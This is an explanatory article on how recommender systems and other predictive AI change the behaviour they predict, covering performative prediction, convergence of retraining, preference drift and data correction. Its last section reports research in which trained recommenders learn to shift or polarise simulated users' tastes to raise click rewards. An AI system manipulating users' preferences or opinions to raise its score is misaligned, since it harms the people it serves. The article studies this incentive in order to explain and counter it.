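# How recommender systems and other predictive AI change the behaviour they predict

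## How can a prediction change the behaviour it predicts?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a person by predicting how that person will respond. Social media feeds, video sites, online shops and music services all use recommender systems. They mostly predict engagement, which means recorded responses such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. If the system predicts that a person will probably watch a video, it puts the video at the top of the screen, which makes the person even more likely to watch it. If the person does, the system uses that data in its next prediction. This cycle is a feedback loop. Similar loops arise wherever an institution acts on forecasts about people, such as when banks set interest rates based on predicted default.

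The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent and holds much of its money in a form it can pay out quickly. A rumour spreads that it is failing. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has collapsed. The false rumour became true because depositors acted on it. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He also noted that the collapse hides the original error, because whoever spread the rumour can cite it as proof that they were right all along.

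Merton was writing mainly about racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of unions and out of work, many Black workers took the only jobs they could get, at companies whose staff were on strike. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton observed that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members.

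Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turned the concept into a sequence that researchers can test. A teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and so gives the pupil harder material and more encouragement, which leads the pupil to do well. The test is whether the pupil would have done worse if the teacher had believed the pupil mediocre. If so, the belief helped to create the result; otherwise, it only reflected the pupil's existing ability. Biggs adds that the people involved must wrongly think the belief only reflected ability, which is an easy mistake because beliefs often do. He also loosens Merton's requirement that the belief start out false, allowing it to be arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have produced a different reality. That suits feeds, where "this person will watch the cooking video" is often neither true nor false until the software has decided what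 to show.

Predictions can also defeat themselves, which Merton mentions only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy". *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that forecasts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people act on it. In *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because of a high risk score, and the larger payments help cause the default. A hospital arranges extra care for a discharged patient with a high risk score for readmission, and the patient stays well instead of returning.

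Merton's depositors had to hear the rumour and believe it to make it come true. A recommender system orders the items in a feed using a prediction that the viewer never sees, so the viewer can fulfil it without knowing that anyone made it.

### How a feed ranks posts and learns from the result

In May 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published code and notes that describe its "For You" feed in unusual detail (X, 2026). Other platforms differ in the specifics.

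Each time a person opens the feed, the software first gathers candidates. One component collects recent posts from accounts the person follows. Another searches everyone else's posts using a numerical profile of the person. A neural network produces this profile, called an embedding, by converting the person's characteristics and past engagement into a long list of numbers. A companion network converts every post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. The lists end up arranged so that a person's profile matches the kinds of post that person has responded to, though no single number in the profile has to stand for "likes chess" or "votes Green". Filters then remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

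A second and larger model estimates, for each surviving candidate, the probability that this person will take each of fifteen actions. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. The ranking score, the number by which the feed orders its items, is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

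In August 2026 X released the weights as well. The company said it wanted to let people judge for themselves whether the platform limits their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the weights. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report to the moderators −234.

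Some readers took that last figure to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a correction the next day. The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has collected. Likes are on average more than a thousand times as probable as reports. Even if they were exactly a thousand times as probable, the report term would subtract only 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term adds, so the two terms together would still raise the average post's score.

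The system then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author so that nobody fills the screen. Engineers chose all of these numbers and can change them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis of an earlier code release, found that Twitter did not appear to predict whether a person would pause on a post; the 2026 list includes that prediction. The same analysis warned that platforms change their weights frequently. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also pointed out that outsiders cannot confirm that X's servers run the code it published.

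Then the person responds, or scrolls past, and the software records it. The person's recent history feeds into their profile the next time the feed loads, so a few likes in the morning can change the posts they see that afternoon. More slowly, engineers retrain the models on the accumulated responses of all users, which changes how the software interprets everyone's history. Researchers in a field called performative prediction study mathematically whether repeated retraining stabilises or diverges.

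### A small example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed must show a viewer named Ana one of two videos. Each video's score is the predicted minutes of watching plus 5 times the predicted probability of a like.

| Video | Predicted minutes | Predicted chance of a like | Score | What the log holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2.0 | 0.10 | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Ana watched 2.1 minutes, no like |
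| Chess | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 | Nothing |

The system shows Ana the cooking video. She watches for 2.1 minutes, close to the predicted 2.0, so the model looks accurate. Suppose she would have watched the chess video for three minutes. The model's estimate for chess was then 1.8 minutes too low, but the error doesn't appear in the log because Ana was never shown that video. At the next retraining, the software has one more piece of evidence that Ana watches cooking videos and nothing new about her interest in chess.

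The weight engineers give to a like also affects which data the company collects. If they had multiplied the chance of a like by 10, cooking would have scored 3.0 and chess 3.2. Ana would have seen the chess video, and the company would have discovered the error.

Real systems can fill in some of this missing data. People with histories like Ana's may have watched the chess video, and the system uses their responses to estimate her interest. Some platforms also show items that their ordinary scores would have ranked too low to be seen. X, for example, boosts certain posts from small accounts when few people have seen those posts yet. But some data is still missing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the feedback in such cases as self-censoring. When a system underestimates a person's interest in a category, it rarely shows that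 category, so the person produces little data about it and the underestimate persists.

### Four things a loop can change

The claim that "the algorithm changed what people want" may mean several things, and the example of Ana helps distinguish them.

The loop changes the record from which the system learns. After one evening, Ana's file contains more about cooking, though Ana herself may not have changed. The purest case is lending, where a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved, so its past decisions shape its data even if no applicant's finances change. Fybish and Susnjak call this a model feedback loop.

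A prediction can also change what a person does without changing their taste. Ana watched cooking when she could have watched chess. Someone who enjoys both equally will tend to watch whichever comes first, and will go back to watching both equally as soon as the order is random.

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or enjoys. After months of cooking videos, Ana might come to love them and look for them on sites that have no data about her. A habit is similar but doesn't depend on liking. She might open the app every night at eleven out of routine and enjoy it less than she used to. Unlike a simple response to the screen, both the taste and the routine last for at least a while after the recommendations stop.

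Last, the loop can change what the person believes. Beliefs can change independently of everything above. Ana could watch political videos for a year because they are entertaining and still hold the same opinions. Or she could pick up a false belief about a vaccine from a single clip and never watch another like it.

Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for another. A platform's logs can show that people watched more cooking videos after a change in the ranking, but not, on their own, whether people came to like cooking more, because the logs record choices among options the software selected. To study tastes, researchers need to see what people choose from a neutral set of options, or after the recommendations have ended. To study beliefs, they need to ask people what they believe. Similarly, a survey that finds no shift in political opinion does not show whether the feed changed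 what people read.

### Why a correct prediction does not show influence

How accurately software predicts people does not show how much it influences them. Astronomers predict the return of Halley's comet very accurately without affecting it, and a feed that correctly predicts that a lifelong football fan will watch the cup final has not made anyone watch football. A prediction can also be wrong because it had so much influence, as when a traffic forecast leads drivers to leave one road and fill another.

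Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a platform can make its predictions more accurate. It can learn, by fitting its model better to people as they are, or it can steer, by moving people towards behaviour that its model predicts well. Both raise the measured accuracy, so an observer cannot tell from the accuracy figure which one the platform used.

Comparing people who saw an item with people who did not is no better, because the software showed it to the people most likely to respond. They would have watched more cooking than the others even without the recommendation.

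To measure a feed's influence on someone, we would need to know what the same person would have done at the same moment with a different feed, which nobody can observe. A randomised experiment can estimate the average influence by letting chance decide who receives which feed. Suppose it gives half of 10,000 viewers (the figures are again invented) the ordinary ranking, with cooking at the top, and the other half a shuffled one. The random split makes the two halves alike on average in taste, age, free time and everything else, including things nobody measured. If 60% of the first half and 45% of the second watch the cooking video, the ranking raised viewing by 15 percentage points. A forecast of 60% for the first half would have been exactly right, even though three quarters of that viewing would have happened anyway. The same forecast would have been just as accurate if 60% of both halves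 had watched, but the ranking would then have had no effect on viewing.

Some people in each half will never open the app. Analysts usually keep them in the comparison, because dropping them could undo the balance that random assignment created. This comparison gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not each person received the treatment.

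Researchers in medicine and education applied this logic to self-fulfilling beliefs long before anyone applied it to feeds. In the placebo experiments that Biggs describes, researchers tell one randomly chosen group of patients that they are getting a painkiller but inject an inert substance, and leave a second group untreated. Pain often fades without treatment, so the belief accounts only for whatever relief the first group reports beyond the second group's. In a 1968 school experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked pupils at random, told their teachers that these children had special potential, and compared them with their classmates at the end of the year.

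Several attempts to replicate the classic expectancy studies have failed, and pooled analyses show small to moderate effects. Teachers' expectations correlate with pupils' performance mainly because teachers judge their pupils fairly accurately. Biggs suggests that teachers in later studies may have grown suspicious of psychologists who gave them lists of gifted children, and he treats experimental results as a lower bound on how much belief can affect outcomes. He may be right, but a weak effect would produce the same results. Either way, these studies are a warning for anyone studying feeds, because a forecast can correlate strongly with an outcome while having only a modest effect on it.

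An experiment can show that a change in recommendations altered behaviour without showing why. Luo and colleagues studied a short-video platform that ran a campaign against late-night use. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and overall engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Random assignment makes it hard to doubt that the campaign caused the rise. Luo and colleagues argue that these users already liked celebrity videos more than the system had estimated. On this account, the campaign produced data that corrected the estimate, which changed the users' feeds and then their behaviour, but not their tastes. Viewing would also have risen if some users had acquired a new taste or habit during the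 campaign. Random assignment alone cannot separate the two explanations, so Luo and colleagues support theirs with other patterns in the logs, such as differences between users who had seen much celebrity content before the campaign and users who had seen little.

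## When does the loop settle, and when does it run away?

When engineers repeatedly retrain a recommender system, its predictions may settle at values that match the behaviour they cause. They may also swing back and forth, or climb until they reach a limit.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast an economy with statistics, because people would act on any forecast that carried authority. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered in 1954 that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. A forecast of 0 cannot lead to an outcome below 0, and a forecast of 1 cannot lead to an outcome above 1, so at least one forecast must equal the outcome it leads to.

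Repeatedly correcting a forecast may never produce one that comes true. Suppose that whenever a traffic service predicts that a share q of drivers will take the coast road, a share 1 − q take it. A forecast of 50% would be right. But if the service starts at 30% and then forecasts whatever share it observed the day before, it observes 70%, forecasts 70%, observes 30%, and keeps alternating.

### A forecast that is right because someone made it

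The modern field began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner co-wrote. In ordinary machine learning, engineers assume that data come from one fixed distribution, meaning a fixed set of probabilities for what people will do. They look for the model with the lowest average loss, a number that measures how far predictions fall from outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of behaviour once that model is in use, and

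performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data its own use produces.

In an example with invented figures, a system places a video higher on the page when it predicts a higher chance of a click, and a forecast of q makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.5q. Even if the forecast is 0 and the video sits at the bottom, one viewer in ten clicks. At each retraining, the system uses the click rate it just observed as its next forecast.

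| Forecast | True chance of a click | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.145 |
| 0.175 | 0.1875 | 0.1525 |
| 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.160 |

The forecast rises from 0.1 to 0.15, then to 0.175 and on towards 0.2, halving the remaining distance each time. At 0.2 it is correct, because 20% of viewers click. But only 10% would have clicked at a forecast of 0, so half of the clicks happen because the system predicted them.

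The expected squared error is 0.10 + 0.3q, which gives 0.16 at the stable forecast and 0.10 at the optimal forecast of 0. The optimal forecast is slightly wrong, since one viewer in ten still clicks, but its error is lower because an event that happens one time in ten is easier to predict than one that happens one time in five. A forecaster free to choose the outcome would therefore steer viewers towards clicking less often.

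Ordinary retraining does not find that optimum. Suppose the forecast is 0.2 and engineers test a forecast of 0 on their existing data, in which 20% of viewers click. The error rises from 0.16 to 0.20, so they reject the change. If they had deployed it, clicking would have fallen to 10% and the error to 0.10. If they started from 0 instead, they would accept a worse forecast. Only 10% of viewers in their data would click, so a forecast of 0.1 would appear to cut the error from 0.10 to 0.09. Once they deployed it, the error would be 0.13.

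Steering behaviour to make predictions more accurate does not necessarily reduce clicks. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias grows with the forecast. The optimal model makes the coin more lopsided than the stable model does, because lopsided coins are easier to predict. Most feeds are rewarded for engagement rather than accuracy, which creates different incentives.

Engineers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data they have and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that it is optimal, they would need to know how people would behave under every other model, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model even when a better one exists.

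### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the distribution of people's behaviour moves when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. In the click example, raising the forecast by 0.1 shifts 0.05 of probability from "no click" to "click", so ε is 0.5.

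The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. When γ is small, the loss can be nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change in the data can move the best model a long way. The smoothness, β, is the greatest rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model changes. For squared error, γ and β are both 2.

The ratio β/γ limits how far the best model moves when the data move by one unit. Multiplying it by ε gives the limit on how far the next model moves when the current one moves by one unit. If the product is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that product. In the click example the product is 0.5, so the distance halves each round.

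On the coast road ε is exactly 1, so the condition fails and the forecasts alternate. For a loop that runs away, suppose a forecast q makes the chance of a click 0.1 + 1.5q, up to a maximum of 1. Starting at 0.1, the forecast rises to 0.25, 0.475, 0.81 and then 1. It settles at this maximum because everyone clicks, as forecast. The theorem doesn't guarantee convergence above the threshold, but this example shows that it can still happen.

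The theorem needs all of its conditions. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is a straight line instead of a valley, retraining can flip between two extremes for ever, however weakly people react. The neural networks that rank real feeds generally do not have a convex loss, so the theorem does not cover them directly. A companion result bounds the distance between stable and optimal models at 2Lε/γ, where L is how fast the loss changes with the outcome, so the two lie close together when people react weakly. In the click example the bound is 0.5, half the possible range. The actual distance is 0.2, and the stable forecast has an error 60% higher than the optimal one.

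The theorem also assumes that people have no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution of behaviour. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, people react to every model as though it were the first. A viewer who has watched cooking videos for a year would have to respond to the feed exactly as they did on the first day.

### When tastes themselves move

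Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, gave the viewer a memory. They represent a person's interest in an item by a number, positive for liking and negative for dislike, which can change every time the item appears. In the simplest version the system keeps showing one item, and

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

where b is a constant push and k measures how strongly interest feeds on itself. The click example obeys the same equation, with k = −0.5 and b = 0.1, but there the forecast moved and here the taste does. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is above 0, it generally grows exponentially. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 becomes 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty, and an interest of −1 becomes −117. In terms of clicks, the person ends up almost certain to click or almost certain not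 to.

Real responses are partly random, and Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this case. They call interest weakly degenerate if it eventually strays arbitrarily far from where it began. This happens if interest above some level always has some chance of rising, and interest below that level always has some chance of falling. Even a taste that usually drifts back to the middle can meet this condition, because over unlimited time a long run of chance pushes will carry it any distance. Interest is strongly degenerate if it moves away and never returns, which also requires an average outward push that does not fade. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people mean by a rabbit hole, but mathematics cannot show whether human tastes have such a push.

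They then simulated a viewer whose interest in an item changed by a small fixed amount after each click or failure to click. Five recommenders each chose five of 100 items at a time, for 5,000 rounds. All except the one that chose at random soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. The viewer's interests drifted faster when the recommender had better information. Drift was fastest with the recommender that knew which items would strengthen interest most, followed by the one that knew the viewer's current interests exactly, and then by two standard learning algorithms that had to experiment. For the recommender that knew current interests, small random errors sped up the drift because they led it to items that could raise the viewer's interest more, but large errors slowed the drift.

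The best remedy in the simulation was to keep adding new items and keep experimenting, so that no single item appeared too often. Even this failed for the two recommenders with perfect information, which kept recommending the items that worked best.

These results depend on a rule for how clicks change interest, which Jiang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They acknowledge that interest cannot be observed, and that they treated users and items as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects to the independence assumption, because many recommender systems use some people's responses to predict other people's.

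Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, modelled tastes for different items as connected. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of equal length. The person's liking for an item is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Watching an item turns the taste arrow towards it if the person likes it and away if they dislike it. Suppose Ana's liking for a baking show starts at 0.5 and she is very impressionable (a step size of 1 in their equation). If the system shows her only this show, her liking rises to 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98 over three viewings. If it had started at −0.5, it would have fallen towards −1.

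In this model, a system needs very little information about Ana. It can pick any show she mildly likes and keep recommending it until her taste shifts to match, so her high ratings are poor evidence that it found what she originally wanted. Across a population, everyone whose taste starts near an item ends up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

A recommender can try to leave a person's taste unchanged. Repeatedly recommending the available item closest to that taste does not work, because it still pulls the person towards that item. Choosing at random among items on different sides of the person's taste can work, because the pulls roughly cancel. This method needs suitable items, people who become less impressionable over time, and a good estimate of the person's original taste. But the system has to show the person items to get that estimate, which already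 changes their taste.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied a learning algorithm that is designed as if tastes were fixed, when the user's taste actually moves towards whatever the algorithm recommends. In their model, the loop can settle only when the algorithm's estimate matches the user's taste and that taste equals the average of the recommended items, weighted by how often each is recommended. The algorithm can therefore end up with a correct estimate of a taste that its own recommendations produced.

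Whether the loop settles at a balance or runs to an extreme depends on how strongly the algorithm favours its best guess. In the simplest case of the equations from Lankireddy and colleagues, one item is at +1, another is at −1, and a number a sets how strongly the algorithm favours the item it rates higher. If a is 0.5, the user's taste settles at 0 and the two items appear equally often. If a is 2, the balance at 0 is unstable, so the taste moves to about +0.96 or −0.96 and one item fills about 98% of the recommendations. Lankireddy and colleagues also find in their wider model that algorithms that experiment less can polarise users.

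Boredom has the opposite effect. In Jiang and colleagues' equation it corresponds to a negative k, so interest in a repeated item settles instead of growing without limit. If the reaction is too strong (k below −2), however, interest swings more and more widely. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulated effects in both directions. Mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar, could raise engagement. When taste depended on surprise, a viewer's first good recommendation beat her expectations and drew her towards similar items. Her expectations then rose, the surprise wore off, and her engagement fell as her preference weakened.

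### How a wrong estimate confirms itself

The system kept underestimating Ana's interest in chess because it never showed her the chess video. A system can also stay wrong when it has plenty of data. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, in which people enjoy a style more as it becomes familiar and less once they have heard too much of it. The platform in the model wrongly treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality.

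Suppose Ana rates a song 9 out of 10 if she hears it once a week and 5 if she hears it every day. The platform plays it every day, records fives and concludes that the song is a 5. Each day's rating supports that conclusion, and the log contains no evidence that a rest would bring the song back to 9. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports a version of this that Knight calls straddling, in which the platform moves between a good item it has overplayed and a poor item it plays just often enough to confirm that it is poor.

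Knight calls the outcome a self-confirming equilibrium, because the platform's predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way. This is close to performative stability, but here the listener's enjoyment suffers rather than the accuracy of the forecast.

The same error affects new styles. Listeners may need several hearings before they enjoy an unfamiliar sound, so early tests show low engagement and the platform drops it. Knight imagines an algorithm in charge of all music discovery in 1978 that tests hip-hop on disco and funk fans, then stops recommending it. Even a platform with a perfect model of familiarity could drop a new style if it judged its tests over weeks, since tastes can take years to develop. In the model, moderate prediction errors improve listeners' long-run enjoyment because they lead the platform to pause overplayed music and play unfamiliar music, but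 large errors reduce it.

According to Dolan, Knight supported these conclusions with proofs and 1,000 simulated trials, and recruited no listeners. The conclusions depend on the assumed curve of familiarity and on one curator controlling most of what people hear. Control matters because music can spread in other ways, as hip-hop did through parties and record sales during the years when radio stations played little of it. A listener who hears new music from friends may never fall into the trap Knight describes.

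### Correcting the record for past recommendations

If past recommendations distort the data, engineers can try to remove the distortion before they retrain the system. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) starts with two viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend a drama to both, both rate it highly. The system then recommends more drama and soon treats their tastes as identical. Random recommendations would reveal the difference, but viewers would have to watch many films they dislike.

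Krauth and colleagues weight each observation by 1 divided by the probability that the system would make that recommendation. In an invented example, 100 viewers would watch a chess video for 3 minutes and another 100 would watch it for 1 minute. The system has already predicted which viewers belong to which group, and shows the video to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The log then holds 90 viewings of 3 minutes and 10 of 1 minute, an average of 2.8 minutes. Dividing 90 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.1 makes each group count as 100 viewings. The corrected average is 2 minutes, the same as if the system had shown the video to everyone.

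The company knows these probabilities because its own software generated them. Krauth and colleagues also adapted the method to systems that never recommend an item to the same person twice, where the probability drops to zero after the first showing. In their simulations, the correction improved recommendations more than earlier methods did and could reduce the tendency to treat everyone alike.

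The correction cannot recover a response to something the system had no chance of showing. If the feed always puts cooking first and never shows chess to people like Ana, reweighting the data cannot show how long they would have watched chess. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a single viewing with a probability of 1 in 1,000 counts as 1,000 viewings, so one unusual person can distort the average. Krauth and colleagues also assume that recommending an item to one person does not affect other people's ratings, or that person's ratings of other items, at the same moment. That is doubtful wherever people discuss what they watch or compare one video with the next.

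Most importantly, the method corrects estimates of a person's tastes but does not reverse any changes that recommendations have made to those tastes. For systems that never repeat an item, it assumes a person would respond to a given recommendation the same way at any time. Krauth and colleagues suggest allowing tastes to vary with the date, but their causal diagram has no arrow from recommendations to tastes. If months of cooking videos have made Ana love cooking, a corrected estimate will accurately show that she loves cooking.

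### Whether the effects fade or build up

Memory alone does not make a loop run away. The click example gains memory if the chance of a click is 0.1, plus 0.3 times the current forecast, plus 0.2 times the previous one. The same model can now produce different behaviour depending on what came before it, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Yet if both forecasts start at 0.1, the next ones are 0.15, 0.165 and 0.18, and they still approach 0.2, but more slowly. If instead every round permanently adds 0.01 to the chance of a click in the original formula, the value the forecast approaches rises each round, and the forecast follows it up to 1.

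According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Brown and colleagues extended the theory in 2022 to populations whose reactions develop over time, proving that retraining still converges if a broader measure of sensitivity is small enough. Applying this result to a real feed would require measuring how quickly the effects of past recommendations fade.

An experiment could test whether a ranking model has lasting effects by giving randomly chosen people one model, then a different one, then the first again, while a comparison group keeps the first throughout. If users' behaviour depends only on the current model, the two groups should behave alike as soon as the first model returns. A gap that closes slowly would suggest that the second model's effect fades over time, and a gap that remains would suggest a lasting change in taste or habit.

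The engineers would have to stop both models from learning during the experiment. Otherwise a lasting gap could come from what the models had learned rather than from any memory in the users, as may have happened after the bedtime campaign on the short-video platform.

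## Does a system trained on engagement have a reason to change its users?

A feedback loop can change what people like even when the change doesn't raise the system's score. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a system that recommended whatever the viewer currently liked best still made the viewer's interests drift. But some systems could score better by changing their users, and training tends to favour whatever raises the score. Whether a system has this incentive depends on which responses count towards its score and how long after a recommendation they still count.

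Here, a system has an "incentive" to do something if doing it would raise the score that engineers train it on, even if the system has no wishes or plans.

### A two-day example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed shows Ana one video today and one tomorrow. Today she would click on a cooking video with probability 0.5 and on a chess video with probability 0.4. Seeing the chess video would give her a taste for chess, and tomorrow she would click on another chess video with probability 0.7. Seeing the cooking video would not change her tastes.

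| Videos shown | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Chess, then chess | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A system scored only on the next click shows Ana a cooking video today, because she is more likely to click it (0.5) than a chess video (0.4). Showing chess today would raise the chance of a click tomorrow to 0.7, but that doesn't count towards the system's score. If Ana took up chess for some other reason, the system would start showing her chess videos, but it gains nothing by causing the change. A system rewarded for clicks on both days shows chess today, since it loses 0.1 expected clicks today and gains 0.2 tomorrow.

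Engineers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Chess is then worth 0.4 + 0.7γ and cooking 0.5 + 0.5γ, so chess has the higher total only if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0 the system is myopic, meaning that only the immediate response counts. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that maximise total reward over time, usually uses a higher γ.

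The engagement totals would be the same whether Ana was delighted to have discovered chess or regretted the habit. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. In either case, a long-horizon system would gain by moving people towards the tastes that produce more engagement.

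### Incentives that a training method can hide or reveal

Engineers might try to remove the incentive by keeping the system myopic, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this is harder than it sounds. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would raise the score but the training method would not find it, even with plenty of data. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the system is still scored the same way.

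In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point in the current round and subtracts a full point in the next. The researchers trained programs only on the current round's points, so the programs should have defected, and those trained with an ordinary learning algorithm did.

The next experiment added population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side and copies of the best-scoring fifth periodically replace the worst-scoring fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. A program that happened to cooperate was still collecting points from its earlier moves when scores were compared, so it scored well and was copied.

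Cooperation also appeared without any selection. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, with γ set to 0. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Because the algorithm mostly repeated its last move, its cooperative moves tended to follow other cooperative moves and coincide with high scores. It therefore credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned.

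They then simulated a news site. They assumed that readers became more interested in any topic the site put at the top, and that readers who liked the top article came back more often. Small neural networks learned to predict which article a reader would click. Population-based training made the networks accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and after a few hundred steps a single type of reader usually dominated the site. Among networks with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with population-based training had changed their readers more than equally accurate networks trained without it.

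Krueger and colleagues built a shift in readers' interests into their simulation, so those interests would have shifted under any training method. They found that selection increased the shift. A company does something similar, though more slowly and with far fewer candidates, if it trains ranking models on clicks and then keeps whichever version brought the most people back in a month-long trial.

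Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another program would benefit from any change it made. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

### A simulated system that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system with an explicitly long horizon. They say a system can learn user tampering if its recommendations can change a user's tastes or opinions in a way that would increase its expected reward. A trained system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change people.

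Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a Q-learning system that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. The system receives a reward of one point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each time the system shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this effect, in simplified form, from research on social media users.

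The system learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified the user's political side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often. It used the same strategy for left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and for partisan users it had not encountered in training. For the centrist user, whom the articles could not polarise, it recommended centrist articles.

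Each right-wing article shown to the strong left user brings in 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one. If eight of them were enough to raise the user to the 75% limit, the system would lose 2.4 expected clicks but gain an extra 5.25 from the next 15 left-wing articles, a net gain of 2.85.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then kept recommending whichever had done best. It earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. The similar rewards also mean that the polarising strategy brought in little extra engagement, even in a simulation designed to make polarisation possible. The crude rule polarised some users too, because its random choices included a few opposing articles.

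The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists. The simulation had five types of user, three sources and a fixed rule for how opinions change, and the algorithm could train for as long as necessary. A real platform has millions of items and noisy responses, and its users' opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the feed.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

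Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change people before deploying it. They train a neural network on logs of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. The network estimates a person's current tastes from their history, and an assumed rule turns those tastes into the chance of choosing each item on offer. To test a new recommender, they have it offer items, use the network to simulate a choice, and add that choice to the history. Repeating these steps produces a forecast of how the person's tastes would develop under the new recommender.

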